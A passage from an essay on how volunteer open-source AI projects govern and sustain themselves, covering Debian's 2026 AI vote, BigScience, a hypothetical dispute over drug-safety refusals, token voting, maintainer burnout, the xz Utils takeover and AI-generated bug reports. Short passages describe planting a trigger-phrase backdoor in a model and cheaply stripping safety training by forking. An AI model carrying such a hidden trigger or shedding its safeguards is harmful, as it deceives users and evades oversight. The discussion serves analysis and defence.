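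Wikipedia, by contrast, began to lose active editors in 2007. Tom Simonite reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2013 that the English edition had gone from more than 51,000 to about 31,000. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, blamed part of the decline on the defences editors had built against a flood of bad contributions, including software that helped them reject edits quickly. According to Governance Across Borders' *Algorithmic Bureaucracy as an Explanation for Wikipedia's Editor Decline* (2013), the share of newcomers who would have made good editors had not changed since 2006, but more of them had their work reversed. Fewer newcomers then stayed. The rules had also become harder to change, especially for newcomers. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated the parts of the analysis they could on hundreds of Wikia wikis and got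 similar results.

An AI project needs even stricter filters, because a malicious contributor could plant a hidden fault in the model. But software that gives less weight to raters who disagree with the existing ratings treats a newcomer with different values the same as a careless one, so the founders' preferences become the reward signal.

### Debian's constitution and its vote on AI

Debian has governed itself since 1998 under a written constitution, last amended in 2022. Under it, nobody has to do any work, but members must not actively work against decisions properly made. Each developer decides about their own work. The developers elect a leader every year, and the leader appoints delegates to jobs such as admitting members but can't reverse a delegate's decision. A technical committee of up to eight people can overrule a developer by a three-to-one majority. The whole membership can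 overrule the leader by a simple majority and the committee by two to one. Members can also change the constitution by a three-to-one majority.

Any developer can put a proposal on the ballot with the support of five others. Voters rank the options, which always include "None of the above", and the project secretary compares every pair. An option wins if it beats each of the others and enough voters prefer it to "None of the above". The minimum is 1.5 times the square root of the number of developers, or 49 voters for a project with 1,045 developers.

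Debian used this system in August 2026 to decide whether contributors could use language models in their work. When the question came up in 2024, few contributors seemed to support an outright ban, according to *Debian dismisses AI-contributions policy* (Brockmeier, 2024). In February 2026 the developer Lucas Nussbaum circulated a draft titled *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions*, noting that an AI tool had suggested one of its clauses. By August the ballot had eight proposals. The results come from Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), with votes for each option first.

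| Option | Against "None of the above" | Against the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI contributions in the Social Contract | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| Reject AI as far as practical | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| Disallow AI output but allow AI as a research aid | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| Discourage AI because of climate damage | 225–176 | 154–244 |
| Accept AI in Debian-specific work | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| Allow AI with conditions, including disclosure | 267–139 | 148–203 |
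| Discourage AI but leave the choice to contributors | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| Neither endorse nor prohibit AI; contributors answer for their work | 281–126 | Winner |

Voters preferred disallowing AI output to having no policy by 213 to 192, so that rule would have passed if it had been the only proposal and preferences had been the same. A proposal to permit AI output would also have passed on its own. Whoever chooses the question can therefore choose the result, and Debian limits that power by letting any six developers add an option.

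Debian counted 425 votes, a turnout of 41 per cent. The 203 people who preferred the winning option to its closest rival were 19 per cent of all developers. Turnout in leadership elections fell from 60 per cent in 1999 to 33 per cent in 2026, according to Debian's figures, though membership roughly tripled over that period.

Writing before the result in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) welcomed the secret ballot, having hesitated to discuss the vote publicly for fear of losing friends. Hertzog expected some developers to leave whichever side won. Antoine Le Gonidec, who had sponsored four of the restrictive options, left the day after voting closed. It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* quotes Le Gonidec as unwilling to be "seen as a part of Debian under these new rules". Debian's voting system produced a clear decision on a bitter question within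 about five weeks of formal debate and voting, but the project lost at least one developer.

Debian's formal rules haven't removed informal power. In February 2026 a former project leader resigned from the project, complaining of "sites of personal power in project administration". Rules also accumulate, and the former developer Joey Hess left twelve years ago because many individually reasonable decisions had made the project "too slow to turn".

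### How BigScience decided

BigScience, which built BLOOM, had only about a year to make its decisions. Its 2022 paper on the model describes 30 working groups, each with chairs, on subjects such as data, model design and evaluation, and people could join several. The organisers started with some of the world's most widely spoken languages, then let any three or more fluent speakers add another if they committed to choosing its sources and guiding how the project processed them. Giving a say to people who take on the work suits volunteers well, but the rule left out any other language without three such speakers in the project.

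Participants also wrote an ethical charter of shared values such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility, but it couldn't settle every conflict between them. For example, openness is a reason to release a model to everyone, while responsibility may be a reason to restrict it. BigScience compromised with a licence that let anyone download BLOOM but prohibited a list of uses, including giving medical advice.

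In practice, the working groups' chairs and the central organisers, many of them employees of Hugging Face, had the final say in BigScience, which did not hold votes of its whole membership as Debian does. The French supercomputer's schedule also limited how long they could argue. This was probably sensible for a one-year project. But the licence has outlasted the organisation, and a clinic that wants the ban on medical advice relaxed has no membership to petition.

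### A dispute over refusals

Suppose 1,000 contributors have built a chatbot and disagree about what it should tell people who ask how to take illegal drugs more safely. Some work in clinics and want full answers, because these people will take the drugs anyway. Others want the model to refuse, because they fear that advice will encourage teenagers. A third group would allow warnings and emergency advice, but no doses. Only 340 of the 1,000 take part in the decision.

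| Contributors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Refuse | Warnings only | Full answers |
| 120 | Full answers | Warnings only | Refuse |
| 70 | Warnings only | Full answers | Refuse |

The engineers who write internet standards decide by **rough consensus**. Without taking a vote, a chair looks for a decision that answers every serious objection, even if some people still disagree. This works best when evidence can settle the dispute. This dispute is partly about values, so objections will remain. If the chair makes no decision because of them, the model will keep doing whatever its earlier training taught it. If the chair declares that "warnings only" has enough support, one person has great power. Contributors who lack the time or the English to keep arguing go unrepresented.

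In a member vote where everyone names one option, refusal wins with 150 votes, although 190 voters like it least. With Debian's ranked ballots, the compromise, "warnings only", wins by beating refusal 190 to 150 and full answers 220 to 120. The 660 contributors who didn't vote have no influence, and neither do drug users and their families unless they are contributors.

**An elected council.** Seven councillors could hear from doctors and work out what counts as a warning, which voters can't do on a ballot. But the result depends on how members elect them. Suppose one slate of candidates favours refusal and another favours answering in some form. If each voter has seven votes and the top seven candidates win, the 190 can fill every seat and leave the other 150 unrepresented. A proportional system would divide the seats about four to three. Either way, people outside the project have no vote,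 and members may choose councillors based on other issues, such as release dates.

The losing side can fork the project by copying the weights and training its own version. This is cheap, as Lermen and colleagues showed when they undid Llama 2's safety training. A fork gives contributors who want full answers everything they asked for. Those who want refusal get a model that refuses, but they wanted to keep the advice from teenagers, who can now use the other version. Forking therefore favours whichever side wants the model to do more. Anyone harmed by the permissive version is left unrepresented, because votes in the original project can't bind the new one.

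The first three methods determine only what the official version does. A project can enforce its decisions on everyone if it hosts the model itself and keeps the weights private, but it then gives up the openness that attracts many volunteers.

### Votes in proportion to tokens

Decentralised training networks that pay in tokens often let people vote with those tokens. A group that makes decisions this way, usually with one vote per token, is called a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). In *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, a former head of growth at Arbitrum, a large DAO, recalls that about 10 per cent took part in votes. The essay calls this "rational non-participation", because most people correctly saw that their views would make little difference. One spending proposal passed because its backers held enough tokens, not because it was the best use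 of the money.

When turnout is 10 per cent, anyone with just over 5 per cent of all tokens can outvote all other voters combined. Such holdings are common. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported in 2022 that, across ten major DAOs, fewer than 1 per cent of token holders had 90 per cent of the voting power. Token voting therefore works much like shareholder voting, and in the drug dispute the largest investors could decide what the model refuses.

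### Whether volunteers are more legitimate than a company

A volunteer project has some democratic advantages over a company. Contributors can read the arguments, propose alternatives, vote, and leave with a copy of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their models' rules without asking their users, whose main recourse is to stop using the product.

Volunteers choose themselves, so OpenAssistant's contributors, who were mostly young men, had no mandate from the people who would use its models. Debian's vote mainly governed what its own members could submit, whereas a rule about which requests a model refuses mostly affects people outside the project. Those people can sue a company or ask a regulator to act against it, but if a model was built by scattered, anonymous volunteers, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

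Volunteers therefore have a better claim than a company to decide how their own text and ratings are used, but no better claim to decide what risks strangers should bear. The Arbitrum essay recommends panels of ordinary people for such decisions. It cites the Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, whose recommendation on abortion won a referendum by two to one. A volunteer project could ask a similar panel to decide a few basic rules and leave the rest to contributors.

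Companies can consult the public too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a small model to follow them. That group was far more representative of Americans than OpenAssistant's volunteers, but Anthropic remained free to ignore the group's views in commercial products. A volunteer project could promise to obey a similar panel, but keeping that promise would still depend on the people who control the chips.

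## Whether volunteer projects can last

A volunteer project can agree on good rules for its model and still fail because nobody is left three years later to apply them. Volunteers can finish building a model and take credit for it, but keeping it safe takes work for as long as anyone uses it. Somebody has to watch for new kinds of misuse, repair faults and answer people who report harm.

Handling complaints fits Benkler's theory of peer production badly. A volunteer may rate a chatbot's answer out of curiosity, but a report that the chatbot encouraged a suicidal user needs a prompt response whether or not it interests anyone. *EleutherAI* (2022), an account of that group's volunteer years, says members started projects on questions that interested them, often after reading newly released work. Complaints don't attract volunteers in this way, and Debian had the same difficulty when its whole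 data protection team stepped down.

In software development, a maintainer has lasting responsibility for reviewing, repairing and releasing a shared project. Sonar's undated survey *Maintainer burnout is real* found that 22 per cent of maintainers had quit a project and another 36 per cent had considered quitting. They most often blamed competing demands on their time, loss of interest and burnout.

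### How quickly contributors leave

If a project starts with 1,000 contributors and 5 per cent of those who remain leave each month, 1,000 × 0.95ⁿ are left after *n* months. Half have gone after about 13.5 months, and about 46 remain after five years. To stay at 1,000, the project has to recruit 50 people a month, or 3,000 over five years. These figures depend heavily on the monthly rate of departure.

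| Share leaving each month | Half have gone after | Left after five years, without recruits | Recruits needed each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 months | 298 | 20 |
| 5% | 13.5 months | 46 | 50 |
| 10% | 6.6 months | 2 | 100 |

Recruits also take up experienced members' time. If each recruit needs three hours of help a month, 50 of them need 150 hours, which is roughly one full-time job.

In the example, all contributors are equally important, but most projects depend on a few. One is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in his weekly letter of 21 November 2026 that more than 200 people had contributed code that year, but only 14 had made ten or more changes. Losing ten of those 14 could cripple curl, even though losing ten of the occasional contributors would hardly affect it.

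*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) measured this dependence in 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. It estimated each project's "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. The study identified who had written most of each file, then counted how many of these main authors it took to cover half the files. The truck factor was one in 57 per cent of projects and two in another 25 per cent.

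In 16 per cent of the projects, all of these core developers left at some point, usually within the first two years. About 41 per cent of the abandoned projects survived. In most of those, a single newcomer took over, so the project still depended on one person.

Avelino and colleagues counted developers as gone if they had contributed nothing for a year, so some may only have been on a long break. *Myth* (2024), a paper on the loss of core developers, cites a study of 18 projects in which 45 per cent of core developers stopped for at least a year. Those who left had a 35 to 55 per cent chance of returning. But even if they return, a public chatbot could go a year or more without anyone who understands it.

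Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 developers who had taken over abandoned projects. Their main reason for stepping in was that they used the software themselves. Like customer demand, this motive does little to protect strangers. The main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the project.

### How a stranger took over xz Utils

A tired maintainer who gives a newcomer that permission is taking a risk. Lasse Collin took that risk with xz Utils, a free file-compression program included in many versions of Linux, which he had maintained for years without pay. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses emails and project records to reconstruct the takeover.

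In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, useful improvements. The following April Jigar Kumar complained that Collin was slow to accept them, and Dennis Ens soon joined in. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that this was "an unpaid hobby project". They kept pressing him to hand the project over. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports a widespread belief that these critics were fake accounts, created to make Collin accept a second maintainer.

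Tan was the obvious candidate. By the end of June 2022 Collin described Tan as practically a co-maintainer, and by December Tan could change the project directly. The Intercept (2024) notes that nobody else had to approve those changes. Tan published a release for the first time in March 2023 and arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated tests of the program.

In February 2024 Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could give an attacker control of other people's computers, then urged Linux distributors to adopt it. Some included it in their test versions. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by chance while investigating why remote logins had become slow on a test machine. He warned distributors on 28 March, and Debian withdrew the new version the same day. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

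A long trial period wouldn't have stopped Tan, who did useful work for more than two years before attacking. Requiring two people to approve every release would have helped only if the second had time to check it properly, and Collin accepted Tan's help because he was short of time. The companies that relied on xz Utils could have paid for another reviewer, but each could use the program for free and leave that cost to someone else.

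An attacker with Tan's authority over an AI project could similarly train the model to behave well unless a request contained a secret phrase, which ordinary safety tests would be unlikely to include. Freund could trace the fault in xz Utils by examining the program, but nobody can yet read billions of weights and reliably find a hidden behavior. Published training data would help investigators, though repeating a large training run to check it is expensive.

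A volunteer project whose model many people run should find several trusted reviewers before it recruits many more contributors. The reviewers should work for different organisations, so that no single employer or tired reviewer can approve a release alone. The project also needs a way to warn people who have downloaded a faulty model, since it can't change their copies.

### Who pays for upkeep

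Wikipedia and Linux have both lasted at least 25 years. Both rely on paid staff, but they get the money in very different ways.

Unpaid editors write Wikipedia, while the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation employs engineers and lawyers and runs the servers. The foundation's revenue was about $185 million in the year to June 2024, mostly donated by some eight million people. No single donor has much influence, but the foundation has to keep readers giving. In 2022 editors of the English edition objected that its planned appeals misled readers about how badly it needed money, and the foundation changed them.

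Wikipedia also needs people to keep visiting the site, because that is where they see those appeals. In October 2025 the foundation reported that human visits had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year, which it attributed partly to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly. A volunteer AI project could have even more trouble raising small donations, because people who run a downloaded model never have to visit the project's website.

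Companies pay for most work on Linux. A 2017 report by the Linux Foundation, an industry-funded non-profit, found that unpaid developers made only about 8 per cent of the changes to its core. Intel, for example, employs people to make Linux work well on its chips. Donations could hardly pay for all these skilled staff, but their employers choose much of what they work on. Companies that paid people to work on a volunteer AI model would bring their customers' priorities to it.

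Public grants can support work that donors and companies neglect, but governments attach conditions. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation, which supports a widely used programming language, gave up a $1.5 million security grant from the US National Science Foundation. The terms would have barred it from running diversity programmes, including ones the grant didn't pay for. Grants also end after a few years, while a popular model may stay in use longer.

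A project can also sell services. Stenberg explains in *The pressure* that support contracts let him and some colleagues work full time on curl. These customers want secure software, as other users do, so the contracts create little conflict over security. A volunteer AI project would find it harder to avoid a conflict of interest, because its most obvious service would be hosting the model for a fee, which would give it the same reason as OpenAI to keep users coming back.

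A project with several modest sources of income can refuse one funder's demands without closing. Large gifts from foundations or wealthy people take less work to collect, but a project that relies on a single large donor could close if that donor loses interest.

### Why OpenAssistant closed and EleutherAI hired staff

OpenAssistant's organisers let the public try its models on a website, which meant running servers and moderating what people submitted. The Decoder lists several companies, including Hugging Face and Stability AI, that gave computing, tools or other help.

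In October 2023 Yannic Kilcher, one of OpenAssistant's founders, announced the end of the project. Willison reports in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the organisers considered it a success because other teams were using the data, but could no longer justify the effort of running the infrastructure and moderation teams. Closing was a responsible choice, since an unmoderated public chatbot could have done harm. The data remained useful after the organisers stopped work, but a chatbot service needs staff every day.

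Many of EleutherAI's core members left for jobs or founded companies, and the group concluded that most contributors could not keep doing advanced research on top of a 40-hour working week. After it became an institute in 2023, more than twenty regular contributors worked full time on research. The NonProfit Times reports that the change also allowed longer projects than volunteers could manage.

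The institute's early backers included Hugging Face, Stability AI, the design company Canva and the cloud company Lambda Labs, according to Data Phoenix's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*. EleutherAI therefore solved its shortage of time partly with money from companies that had their own interests in AI. Its website now lists 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. EleutherAI did its work on removing dangerous biological knowledge from training data after the conversion, though volunteers might have been able to do it too.

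### What AI has changed for maintainers

By 2026 AI could do much of the work that volunteers avoid, such as finding bugs and writing fixes. It had also made it easy for strangers to send maintainers more submissions to check. The curl project has experienced both.

In 2019, curl began paying people who found security flaws. More than 15 per cent of reports used to be correct, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent as people sent in flaws that AI had invented. Curl stopped the payments at the end of January 2026. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the false reports had almost disappeared by spring, but that a flood of mostly accurate ones had replaced them. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about how much he was working.

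The pressure grew in October, when curl received about ten reports a day for a time, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. Curl then made all but the most serious reports public so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, but says the maintainers had to act to survive.

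In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl reports of 45 suspected security flaws at once. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Some of the proposed repairs were almost ready to use, but most of the problems still needed human work. Thirteen days later, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

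AI also brought curl more help. The project had a record 200 contributors in 2026, and five of the 14 most active were newcomers. Stenberg believes many contributors had help from AI. He now spends more time reviewing their work, but thinks a larger team is worth it.

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents who used AI thought it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40 per cent. If each review takes 40 per cent less time but a project receives twice as many submissions, its reviewers still have 20 per cent more work. Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work.

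Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for the effect in the records of 294 popular projects. They used activity in 2023 and 2024 to predict activity in 2025. Projects received 6.8 per cent more proposed changes than predicted, and the share they accepted was about 1 per cent lower than predicted. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18 per cent below the prediction.

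These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, because the researchers had no comparison group and other changes in 2025 could have contributed. The small overall fall in acceptance suggests that most established contributors were still doing usable work. But the drop for one-time contributors matters for a project's survival, because future maintainers usually start with a single contribution.

Some projects have stopped accepting strangers' work. Tldraw, a drawing tool, now automatically closes every change an outsider proposes, according to InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* (2026). This saves reviewers' time, but a volunteer project that has to replace 50 people a month can't do it for long. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 67 per cent of respondents said they would probably require newcomers to show that they understood their own submissions.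 This would still let newcomers contribute, though someone would have to judge their explanations.

Jazzband, a cooperative that maintained 84 software projects, let all 3,135 of its members change the code. In March 2026 its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced that it would close because a flood of AI-generated submissions had made open membership unsafe. Jazzband (2026) also describes an older weakness, which was that every project transfer and important permission went through Leidel. Volunteers who offered to share the work later stepped back. Django Commons, which has taken over some of the projects, has five administrators.

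People who use AI to find faults could check more of their findings themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. A volunteer AI project could ask any company that scans its model to do the same, but it would then depend partly on that company's judgement about which faults matter.

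Reports of harm from a chatbot would be harder to check than reports of flaws in curl. A curl maintainer can usually run the program to see whether a flaw is real, but no comparable test shows whether weeks of conversation made someone's delusions worse. A person with the right training has to read the conversation and decide what to do.
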